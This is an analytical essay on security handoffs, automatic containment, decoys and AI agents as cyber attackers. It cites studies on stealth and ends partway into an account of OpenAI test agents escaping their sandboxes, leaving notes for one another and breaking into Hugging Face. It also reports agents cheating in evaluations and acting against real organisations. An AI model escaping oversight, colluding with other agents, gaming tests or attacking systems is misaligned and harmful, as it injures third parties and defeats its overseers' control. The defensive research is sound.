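The most widely quoted figures on the speed of intrusions come from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, reported it. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities, it was 122 days.

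Dwell time ends at detection, so it leaves out the delay between detecting an attack and stopping it. It also suggests that many victims have a bigger problem than slow approval, because a company that takes 14 days to notice an intruder gains little by saving 39 minutes on triage. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, often through the ransom demand. Alerts may have gone unread for some of the 14 days, since Mandiant describes alerts piling up until staff close them in bulk without proper analysis. The figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they probably exclude attacks that a company's own staff stopped in 18 minutes.

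Some criminals divide the work of an attack. One group breaks into many organisations and passes its access to a second group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the median time between the first group's entry and the handover was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

The 22-second measurement ends when the second group has access, which may be well before that group does anything. The first group used to advertise its access and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the second group can start work whenever it likes. Hehl (2026), in *What Mandiant M-Trends 2026's 22-Second Hand-Off Means for Your SOC*, makes the same distinction between having access and using it. The figure therefore mostly reflects how closely the two groups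 cooperate and does not measure how long a defender has to respond.

In one case that Mandiant investigated, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the handover to a second group, which began working inside the network another 45 minutes later. The second group went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and deploy ransomware. Even Calder's original 77-minute process could have cut off the infected machine before the second group began work, provided that a detector raised the alarm promptly and the analyst did not leave the alert in the slow queue.

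The 22-second median also covers a small share of intrusions. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that handovers appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The fall in the median may reflect a change in which kinds of handover are common more than a change in how fast each kind is. Suppose direct partners always take 20 seconds and sales through a criminal forum always take nine hours. If the direct partners' share rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls from nine hours to 20 seconds, although neither kind has become faster. Mandiant suggests that a shift towards handovers arranged in advance may explain much of the fall.

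Defenders who respond too slowly can lose the access they need to stop an attack. Ransomware groups frequently seize administrative control within hours of getting in. In some cases they then forced password changes on administrators' accounts, which locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts.

### Minor alerts that come first

The first alert in such an attack often looks minor, such as one for a fake browser update on a single laptop. Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a handover is imminent. But if analysts treat every minor alert as urgent, the urgent queue becomes as long as the ordinary one.

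Mandiant recommends reducing the number of minor alerts by giving all staff a set of approved tools, much as CISA advises for administrators. Analysts can also choose which minor alerts to escalate. The malware in the 115-minute case, FAKEUPDATES, comes from a group known to supply a particular ransomware gang, so an alert for it deserves priority even if only one laptop is affected.

One victim suffered two such intrusions in succession. In the first, an employee downloaded a doctored program that let in one criminal group, which passed its access to a second group that stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping with the recovery, the first group got in again through another download and passed its access to a different group. The security team was already on alert and dealt with the intruders within two hours of their arrival, although they had by then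 moved between machines and created accounts. People can evidently respond quickly when they expect an attack, but no team can stay that alert all year.

### Containing an attack before asking

To respond in 18 minutes, Calder would have to switch on automatic containment, which it has so far left off. Microsoft sells a version called automatic attack disruption, which is meant to contain an attack in progress and give the security team more time to deal with it. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, points out in IT-Online that a company can automate a whole investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response.

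Foresite, the security firm where Hehl works, takes the opposite approach. Its AI agents investigate and prepare the containment, and a named person authorises every high-impact action. This is the 38-minute process in Calder's race. Hehl argues, correctly, that it makes actions easier to explain to regulators and insurers, but Foresite also sells this service.

Calder left automatic response off because it might interrupt legitimate work, and that risk remains. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* describes a likely case in which the tool wrongly cuts off a critical machine and a user cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes.

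Whether to accept that risk depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *H* the harm an intruder would do while the engineer decides, and *C* the cost of isolating an innocent machine. Acting at once pays if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). With invented costs:

- One clerk's laptop: *C* = £200, *H* = £20,000, so *p* must exceed about 1%
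- The server that dispatches Calder's lorries: *C* = £60,000, *H* = £40,000, so *p* must exceed 60%

An alert that is right one time in six would justify isolating the laptop immediately, but not the server. But the rule is too lenient for small actions because it doesn't account for how people react. It would let a tool that was wrong 98 times out of 100 isolate laptops, and Calder's staff would demand the tool's removal within a week. Slankamenac suggests, as an illustration, that a company's leaders might accept one or two wrong actions in a hundred, which is probably closer to what an office would tolerate.

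Attackers can also deliberately trigger a defensive response. They can do this with forged traffic, as Ptacek and Newsham warned, or by manipulating an AI agent. Because the agent reads emails, logs and support tickets, an attacker who can get text into any of them may be able to push it towards a particular action. It is unclear how often attackers do this, but defensive responses can themselves be damaging. Mandiant reports that fast-moving ransomware often forces companies to disconnect their own login systems, which stops much of the business. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could get the same result by convincingly imitating ransomware.

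Limiting the number of automatic actions reduces this danger. If Calder's tool may isolate no more than ten of the company's 400 laptops in an hour, a hoax can take only 2.5% of them offline before a person has to decide. But the same limit would slow the tool's response to real ransomware that reached 50 laptops at once.

### Approval according to reversibility

Many of these problems become manageable if the need for approval depends on the action. Slankamenac recommends letting a system act alone when an action has limited impact and is easy to undo. Its authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the company, or change who has access to what. For Calder, this principle might produce rules like these.

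| Action | Result of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End one account's sessions | The clerk signs in again | The tool |
| Isolate one laptop | One person cannot work until an operator releases it | The tool, with review afterwards |
| Disconnect the file server | The whole office loses its shared files | The engineer |
| Shut down the login system | Most of the company stops | The engineer and a director |
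| Erase a machine | Data and evidence may be gone for good | The engineer, after copying the evidence |

The rules have to consider what depends on a machine as well as how easily someone can reconnect it. An operator can reconnect the dispatch server in seconds, but cannot recover the deliveries that Calder missed while it was offline.

Microsoft's products already work partly in this way. Administrators can choose, for each group of devices, whether the software remediates threats automatically or only after approval, and Microsoft recommends full automation. Microsoft says operators can release isolated devices and re-enable blocked accounts. In the preview version of automatic isolation that trackr.live describes, the software fully isolates only staff workstations, though it can still contain servers and domain controllers in narrower ways. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security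 with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains that containment can vary with a device's role to protect critical systems. These sources describe what one vendor offers, which is weaker evidence than figures on how many customers turn these features on or how often the software isolates the wrong machine.

Microsoft advises against excluding machines from automatic disruption because exclusions can weaken protection against serious attacks. Ransomware groups now concentrate on login systems, backups and the software that runs virtual servers, which are also the systems where a mistaken response does the most harm. This is a good reason to act early. The evidence may be weak when the intruder controls only one laptop, but the necessary action causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Once the intruder has reached the domain controller, the evidence is much stronger, but containing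 the attack may mean stopping the whole company.

Calder can also have the engineer approve the containment after it happens. The tool isolates the laptop at 18 minutes, and the engineer reviews the case at 38 minutes and confirms or lifts the isolation. Microsoft's automatic isolation is time-limited, according to a report reposted on longform.social, so a mistaken isolation ends even if nobody reviews it. But the time limit also helps an intruder when nobody is awake. On the night when Calder's engineer slept through his page until six, a one-hour isolation at 02:45 would have ended more than two hours before he read the case.

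## Whether an attacker can learn how a defence is divided

An intruder who knew that Calder's engineer sleeps through his pages could attack at midnight and have all night to work. People who argue that an AI attacker could pass between the parts of a defence usually assume that the attacker can discover such facts, but some are much easier to discover than others.

| What the intruder might know | Example at Calder | How likely |
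|---|---|---|
| Which products are present | The make of the endpoint detector | Often |
| What each product watches | The network detector counts the machines each account contacts, up to a limit of 20 a day | The count, probably; the limit, seldom |
| How findings pass between them | Only the engineer can shut an account, and he is asleep | Rarely |

An organisation will find it hard to keep secret which security products it uses, because vendors, installers and ordinary staff all know. An attacker can also partly guess what those products watch. According to *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), detectors that apply machine learning to network traffic all analyse similar data, so an expert can guess some of the features they use, but complete knowledge is much harder to get.

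Handoffs leave fewer traces because they consist of playbooks, contracts, rotas and habits, which an intruder on a payroll laptop doesn't see. Knowledge of them is also harder to reuse. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* treats the uniqueness of a defence as one reason secrecy may help, and suggests that computer defences such as firewalls often have little uniqueness. What an attacker learns about a widely sold detector at one company applies at the next, while knowing about Calder's sleeping engineer helps only against Calder.

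However, an attacker can guess where the handoffs are from common practice. Published surveys and official guidance show that many organisations leave nights to an outside firm, exempt administrators' tools from detection and have more alerts than they can read. An attacker who guesses that the response will be slow at three on a Sunday morning will often be right. An intruder who got into the security team's email could find out how the work is actually divided.

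### What an intruder learns from silence

An intruder normally can't see the alerts they trigger, which appear on the defender's console. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* identifies three situations in which an intruder can get more direct feedback: the detector is linked to a system that blocks traffic automatically, the intruder has reached the console or its logs, or the intruder has bought the same product to test in private. The paper describes private testing as feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers, a description that fits state-backed groups. But testing would show even these groups only what the product flags, not what Calder's analyst does next.

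An intruder can learn something from a lack of response, though often not much. Suppose an intruder thinks there is an even chance that Calder connects two kinds of alert, sets off both, and sees no response for a day. If Calder acts on connected alerts 90% of the time, the lack of response lowers that chance from 50% to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If Calder acts on them only 20% of the time, it falls only to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Testing a slow defence therefore reveals little about its structure, although an intruder also has less need to understand a slow defence.

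An intruder learns more from a visible response. One who loses access after 77 minutes knows that the whole chain worked, but not that triage took 40 of those minutes. Automatic containment gives this feedback sooner and more consistently, which is a disadvantage of switching it on. Calder could avoid giving this feedback by watching the intruder silently, but the theft would continue. For most companies, stopping the theft matters more than withholding the feedback, particularly since the intruder has to get back in to use what they learned.

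### Adversarial classification

The formal study of attackers who adapt to detectors began largely with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled a filter and a spammer as players in a game. The filter gains by sorting messages correctly, while the spammer gains when a spam message gets through but loses something for each change made to disguise it. The spammer therefore looks for the disguise with the smallest loss, and uses it only if the gain is larger.

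One experiment used a spam filter that scored messages by how common their words were in spam and in legitimate mail. The spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message.

| Situation | Spam missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spammer not adapting | 94 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adapting | 481 |
| Filter that expects the adaptation | 93 |

The improved filter checked whether each innocent-looking message was one the spammer would have produced by disguising spam. It regained all the lost accuracy without blocking any legitimate mail.

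When both sides kept adapting, they never settled. Words that the spammer added came to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. They then began to look innocent again, and the spammer could reuse them. Similarly, a rule that closes one of Calder's seams may send the next intruder to another seam, and Calder cannot safely delete the old rule just because it has stopped firing.

In the experiment, each player fully knows the other's costs, and the spammer also has the filter itself. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn by trial and error. Their simulated spammer sent test messages to an account behind the filter and observed which arrived. In most successful runs, it found a disguise whose cost was at most 17% above the minimum. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending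 on the filter and the list of words.

Lowd and Meek did not design their method to use few messages, and they expected a spammer who knew the field to need far fewer. An AI agent could easily send thousands. But the spammer gets a yes or no answer to every message. An intruder inside Calder mostly gets no answer, however intelligent or patient it is, and may raise an alert with each test.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applies the game to a handoff. In its model, the defender detects an attack only by inspecting an alert linked to it, and the attacker weighs the reward from each attack against the risk of detection. The attacker can also observe the state of the detection system before each move. This makes the model a demanding test for a defence, but a real intruder is likely to have much less information.

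### Designing for an attacker who knows

Defenders can avoid relying on the attacker's ignorance. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers can easily change a stolen key, but not a whole system. By the same reasoning, Calder should not rely on keeping its network detector's midnight reset secret, because former employees or suppliers could reveal it.

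Secrecy can still help as a supplement to other defences. Swire (2001) compares a covered pit with a hidden camera in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who sees it open can avoid it and warn others. The camera may record many trespassers without being noticed. Detectors that raise silent alerts resemble the camera, while automatic blocks resemble the pit. Swire suggests digging new pits and filling in old ones unpredictably, so that every attack is like a first attack.

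Calder could do something similar by choosing 20 of its 400 accounts at random each night and having an analyst review all their records together. An intruder who used one account for 14 days would have a 51% chance of having it reviewed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Knowing the policy would not help the intruder, because the random choice serves as the key. This variation also need not disrupt ordinary work, whereas constantly changing how administrators log in would ruin the baselines that detectors depend on.

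### Searching without a map

An attacker may not need to learn how the defence is divided. Suppose each attempt on a route into Calder has a 2% chance of passing unnoticed, independently of the others, and the attacker makes 200 attempts.

- Chance that at least one passes unnoticed: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%
- Average number noticed: 200 × 0.98 = 196

Stopping after the first unnoticed attempt would help the attacker, but on average 49 noticed attempts come before it. The attacker may also be unable to tell which attempt went unnoticed, because an alert that nobody acts on looks the same from outside as no alert.

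The result depends on how Calder responds to the attempts it notices. The table gives the attacker's chance of making one unnoticed attempt within 200 tries and before Calder ends the campaign.

| Chance that a noticed attempt ends the campaign | Chance that the attacker gets through unnoticed first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

Blind search is worthwhile only where defenders seldom connect or act on the attempts they notice. Unfortunately, that is plausible, because Calder's endpoint detector already raises about a thousand false alarms a day, and 196 alerts spread over a year would add only about one every two days.

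The attacker could also try 200 companies once each. The chance of at least one unnoticed entry is again 98%, and about 196 companies would each have a single alert and little reason to share it. This only works if the attacker is willing to steal from any company, rather than spy on a particular one.

Repeated attempts also have to be at least partly independent to improve the attacker's chance. If the 2% is the chance that Calder's detector is out of order on a given night, 200 attempts that night all pass or all fail, and the attacker's chance stays at 2%. Repeating a method that a rule reliably catches doesn't help either. An adaptive agent has an advantage over a simple script because it can vary its methods, which makes its attempts more independent and harder for defenders to connect.

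### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine (called a honeypot), file or credential that no legitimate user needs, so a single alert from it can justify a response. Suppose 5% of the attacker's attempts on Calder reach a decoy, and Calder acts on every decoy alert but ignores all others. The chance of an unnoticed attempt before Calder responds falls from 98% to 29% (0.02 ÷ 0.07). Calder gets this improvement without having to combine weak alerts.

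But an attacker has to come across the decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small AI model access to a mock database that leaked a real key and had decoys nearby. In the two sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and copied the records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 under each of three conditions.

| What the agent found where the key had leaked | Sessions in which it copied the records | Sessions in which the defence cut it off |
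|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| A fake key that raised an alert when used | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak prevented the theft, and the fake key added a way to detect the attacker. The result is weak evidence about capable attackers because the models were small, there was only one target, and the instructions told the agent where to look. But it is a good reason to fix the real weakness first and to put decoys where an intruder must look.

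### Whether AI agents recognise decoys

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking agent on 8 honeypots and 12 real, deliberately vulnerable machines. The agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, and had between $1 and $5 to spend on model use. They compared three ways of choosing targets: at random, with an equal share of the budget for each machine, and with guidance from honeypot-detection tools and a rule for moving on when a target became expensive.

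| Budget | Real machines confirmed: random | Equal shares | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

These are averages of three runs, so the last row represents totals of 7, 9 and 11 machines. The agent could break into at most four of the 12 real machines, which left little room for a larger difference.

The agents changed course, but the study does not show that they recognised deception. Tools supplied by Xie and colleagues flagged suspicious machines, and a fixed rule determined when the agent left. One tool, which examined machines from outside, identified half the honeypots and wrongly rejected no real machines. Another, used after a break-in, classified all 16 of its cases correctly. But it relied partly on whether the machine could make an outside connection, which the researchers had blocked on the honeypots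 and allowed on the real machines. Removing the rule about expensive targets reduced the guided agent's result the most, from 3.66 machines to 0.33 at $5. That rule concerns spending and would be useful even in a network without honeypots.

The honeypots also kept much of their value as alarms. At $5, the guided agent entered them at the same rate as the random one, 58%. Checking after entry cut each honeypot's average cost to the attacker by 92%, but a monitored honeypot would already have raised its alert when the agent broke in. Even without that check, a honeypot cost the attacker only about 50 cents, so wasting an AI attacker's money is a poor reason to deploy one.

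Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested more directly whether agents recognise honeypots. They gave agents running on three models nearly the same evidence about well-known honeypots, but explained to only some of them what the signs meant. With the explanation, correct identification rose from 19% to 97%, and agents mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The models evidently could use the evidence but rarely did unprompted. These were open-source honeypots with published weaknesses, so the result is weaker evidence about decoys that a company builds itself. An ordinary-looking fake password, for instance, may have no telltale signs.

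Knowing decoys might exist can also slow an attacker down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers in which people who had heard that deception might be present made less progress, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. It is unclear whether AI agents would react the same way.

Newer decoys change during an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services based on what the attacking agent has already done. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the reported result for AgentSnare was no real break-ins on 15 test tasks, with three attempts at each. *AgentTrap* (2026) adapts a honeypot's answers to the agent's behaviour. Such decoys have fewer fixed signs for an attacker to learn, but agents that expect them are a harder test.

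Decoys also become less reliable as companies use AI agents for ordinary work. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as a strong but inconclusive sign of an attack, and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block in the experiments.

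## What AI agents have shown as attackers

The decoy experiments tested how AI agents choose and judge their targets. Other evidence covers longer attacks by agentic attackers, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step intrusions and adapt to what they observe. Most of this evidence measures the agent's capability to reach its goal. To get through a defended network, an agent also needs stealth, meaning it must reach its goal before the defenders act on what they have recorded.

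An agent that steals Calder's payroll files in half an hour and sets off 40 alerts is capable but not stealthy. It may still succeed, because a seam between tools can let a noisy attack through. In the Target breach, the thieves set off urgent alerts and nobody reacted. How quiet an agent has to be therefore depends on how well the defenders connect their alerts and respond to them.

Five properties could help an agentic attacker at a seam, but each could also give it away.

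| Property | How it could help | How it could expose the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence across domains | Each detector records only part of the attack | More detectors record something |
| Parallel work | Each of many victims sees one weak sign | The same pattern appears in many places at once |
| Persistence | The attack outlasts the detectors' time windows | Failed attempts accumulate |
| Speed | The attack ends before the responder acts | No person works at that rate |
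| Sharing of findings | One agent uses a password that another found | One discovery can expose the rest |

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) is a study of how to detect AI systems that act outside human control. One of the experts interviewed for it suggested that agents in different departments might reveal themselves by moving data in a synchronised pattern. He also expected an agent to do far more than its goal required, whereas human attackers save effort. Both are informed guesses about attackers that few defenders have encountered.

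### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported the best-known real case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

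Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploration to a break-in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and decided which data to take. The operators' software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity lasted so long, and banned the accounts over the following ten days.

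The campaign is evidence for all five properties. Claude worked on websites, credentials, databases and internal networks, and it handled several victims in parallel while keeping a separate record of each. It could resume work after interruptions over several days. Its notes let one operator take over from another, which suggests that the attackers lost less information at handoffs than Calder does. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a fuller test of how agents share findings.

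The evidence on how fast AI agents attack is mixed. Claude performed several operations a second at its peak, but in Anthropic's examples it took one to four hours to go from a first scan to a foothold, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Calder's original 77-minute response could have interrupted many attacks at that pace if an early alert had reached the analyst.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Mistakes like these can help defenders, because each time the agent tries a false password, it may leave a record of a failed login.

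Anthropic's account warrants caution. It names no victims and includes no addresses or malware samples, so other defenders cannot compare the campaign with their own logs. It does not explain how Anthropic measured the 80% to 90%, and doing that share of the work does not mean making that share of the important decisions. Anthropic also treats the request rate as proof of an autonomous model, although an ordinary scanning program can send requests just as quickly. The company could read what Claude was doing, which is better evidence than the rate, but outsiders cannot check what it read.

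Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is right, the campaign demonstrates capability but provides very little evidence about stealth. Anthropic detected the campaign as the model's supplier and then notified the affected organisations. Its account does not establish whether the victims' detectors raised alerts that nobody connected, raised none, or lacked the necessary telemetry. GTG-1002 relied mostly on publicly available security-testing tools, which many detectors recognise, so some victims may well have had alerts.

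Suppliers may also be unable to see an attack, because an attacker can run an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on private machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to a summary on AISI's blog.

### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

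AISI has also measured how far agents get through a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first full takeovers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

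| Model | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial system, in three of ten attempts. The first version had never completed it. AISI expects scores to rise further if agents can use more computing power.

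The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the same was true of GPT-5.5's test. The takeovers therefore show that these models can chain many steps across a weakly defended network, but not whether a defender would have noticed. AISI gives the same caveat. In May it said it was adding active defences to its ranges, but no headline on its blog since then announces results from a defended range.

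A July 2026 summary there also reports that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, so some completed runs may have used shortcuts that a real network would not offer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against predicting damage from test scores, but weak evidence about stealth, since the most successful intrusions may not have come to light.

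Agents can also be quick against an easy target. In the 400 test attacks reported in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), agents running on four models typically made their first break-in attempt after about 30 seconds. The study warns against applying that figure elsewhere, because it depends on one test network and on how fast the models ran. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, which would make it hard to catch with rules that match known sequences. But all the agents moved from scanning to attacking, and the study suggests that detectors look for that change.

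### What the failures leave behind

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how agents fail. It tested five models on two attacks in a laboratory copy of a company's Windows network. In both attacks, the agent had to move from one machine to another, gain higher privileges, read a protected file and remove its tools. The agent either followed an expert's plan, drew up its own list of tasks, or was given only the goal and its starting position.

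With an expert's plan, three models completed all nine tasks of the simpler attack in 17 to 33 minutes, but no model completed more than six of the ten tasks in the harder one. Without such a plan, the best agent completed 16 of the 20 tasks it set itself in the simpler attack, taking more than three hours. These figures come from the best of several runs, so a typical run would go worse.

Even successful runs involved many failures. In the simpler attack, the agents needed four attempts at the first task, which included switching off the machine's security software. In another run, they needed nine attempts to install a remote-control program. Some agents failed to obtain an administrator's password, carried on as if they had one, and then failed to log in elsewhere.

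Every extra attempt is another chance to get caught. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's, and each attempt at a step has a fixed, independent chance of triggering an alert that someone acts on. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps without such an alert.

| Chance per attempt | One attempt per step | Three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 91% |
| 1% | 72% | 38% |
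| 5% | 19% | 0.7% |

An agent's mistakes hardly matter in the first row, where defenders almost never act on an alert, but they ruin its chances of success in the last row. An agent that makes many mistakes therefore depends much more on weak handoffs than a skilled one does.

Mamun and colleagues did not measure any of these chances and left detectability to later work. But they list traces in their records that standard security tools recognise: repeated use of a scripting tool, attempts to read passwords from memory, logins with stolen password data, and misuse of shared folders. Even if a tool recognises a trace, it may give it a low severity, or the alert may be missed among many false alarms. The plans also had agents delete their tools afterwards, but the tests checked only whether the files were gone, and deleting a file does not remove an alert that has already reached the correlator.

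### Experiments that looked at stealth

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes an exercise in a test copy of AISI's research platform that ran the same detection systems as the real one. An agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it should not have been able to read. One model found a five-step route, and the computing cost less than £150.

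A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

The basic system missed the agent entirely, because of either a blind spot or weak detection. The advanced system partly detected the same agent and had evidence that a responder could have used. AISI does not report how many alerts there were or when they occurred, so we cannot tell whether the warnings would have come early enough. The exercise was also a search for flaws, and AISI does not mention any instruction to hide.

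Another case at AISI was unplanned. On 28 July 2026, during a cyber test, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The transfers were an ordinary warning sign and were enough to start the investigation, but the agents had evidently already done a good deal by then.

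*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) is the largest comparison of models. Its 14 small tasks are based on mistakes that AI agents had made during real security testing, such as exposing a stolen credential or altering other users' accounts. Each task had a careful solution and a reckless one. Eight models made 771 scorable attempts. The prompt didn't mention stealth, but a panel of three AI models judged whether each attempt was stealthy.

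| Model | Tasks solved | Share of those judged stealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 61% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 85% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 85% |

Opus 4.8 solved the task stealthily in 53.8% of its attempts, more often than any other model. Dawson and Wood conclude that capability and stealth are largely independent. They also suggest that the two quietest models may have solved the fewest tasks because they were cautious.

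A simpler explanation may be that those two models look careful because they failed at the tasks where agents are more likely to be reckless. Most of their stealthy successes came from four tasks that nearly every model usually solved stealthily. Across all the models, stealth depended heavily on the task. All of them were stealthy every time on one task, while on another they succeeded in 70% of attempts and the judges found every success reckless.

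The scores are a poor guide to what a SOC would see, because the test used no real detector. The judges also penalised behaviour that a detector might miss, such as needless damage. Each pair of judges agreed on about 90% to 94% of the attempts, but no human expert checked their verdicts, and all three judges were also among the eight models being tested.

### Whether agents are noisy because nobody asked for quiet

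AI attackers retry failed steps, use familiar tools and do more than they need to. In one *StealthBench* run, an agent had already safely demonstrated the flaw but went on to change an existing project, much as the interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* would have predicted. A defender might conclude from this evidence that AI attackers are too noisy to worry about.

The noise agents make in these tests is weak evidence of how they would behave for a spy who wanted to avoid detection, because stealth has rarely been part of their task. AISI's range did not penalise agents for triggering alerts, so they had no reason to avoid them, and StealthBench's prompt was neutral about stealth. Zheng and Zhu (2026) observe in *ZERO-APT* that researchers almost always test attacking agents on targets that neither detect nor respond to attacks, although their own study and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026)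 included AI defenders.

The reply is right about the tests but doesn't explain all of the noise. Dawson and Wood report that agents in real security work made such mistakes even when they were explicitly told to avoid them. In one benchmark run, Opus 4.8 repeatedly told itself to be careful, but took this to mean saving its limited requests while it looked for ways around a block. These are selected examples, so they show that an instruction can fail but not how often.

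Noise that comes from errors is also harder to remove by instructing the agent to be quiet. An agent that needs nine attempts to install a program has to become more reliable first, and the rise from 16 to 22 average steps on AISI's range suggests that newer models are becoming more reliable. Fewer failed attempts would leave fewer traces, but a more capable agent may also attempt riskier actions, as the most successful models in StealthBench often did.

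A direct test would run the same agent in a monitored network with and without an instruction to avoid alerts, and record which alerts reached a responder in time. It would also need human attackers for comparison. CISA's red teams frequently went unnoticed in real organisations, so an agent could be easier to detect than a good human team and still get through.

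## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, handoff by handoff

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents got through the defences of two companies and left a great deal of evidence behind. OpenAI was testing the agents on its own computers when they escaped onto the internet and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts, and outside investigators have examined more than a thousand of the agents' own records, so we can follow the warnings from one handoff to the next.

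### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work so it could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

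The sandboxes shared a server called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave notes on it for one another, and flaws in the server let them reach the internet. Most of the agents that used this message board were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

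On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing system return some of its own credentials. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of its data-processing workers and copied private source code and test data.

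### Warnings at OpenAI

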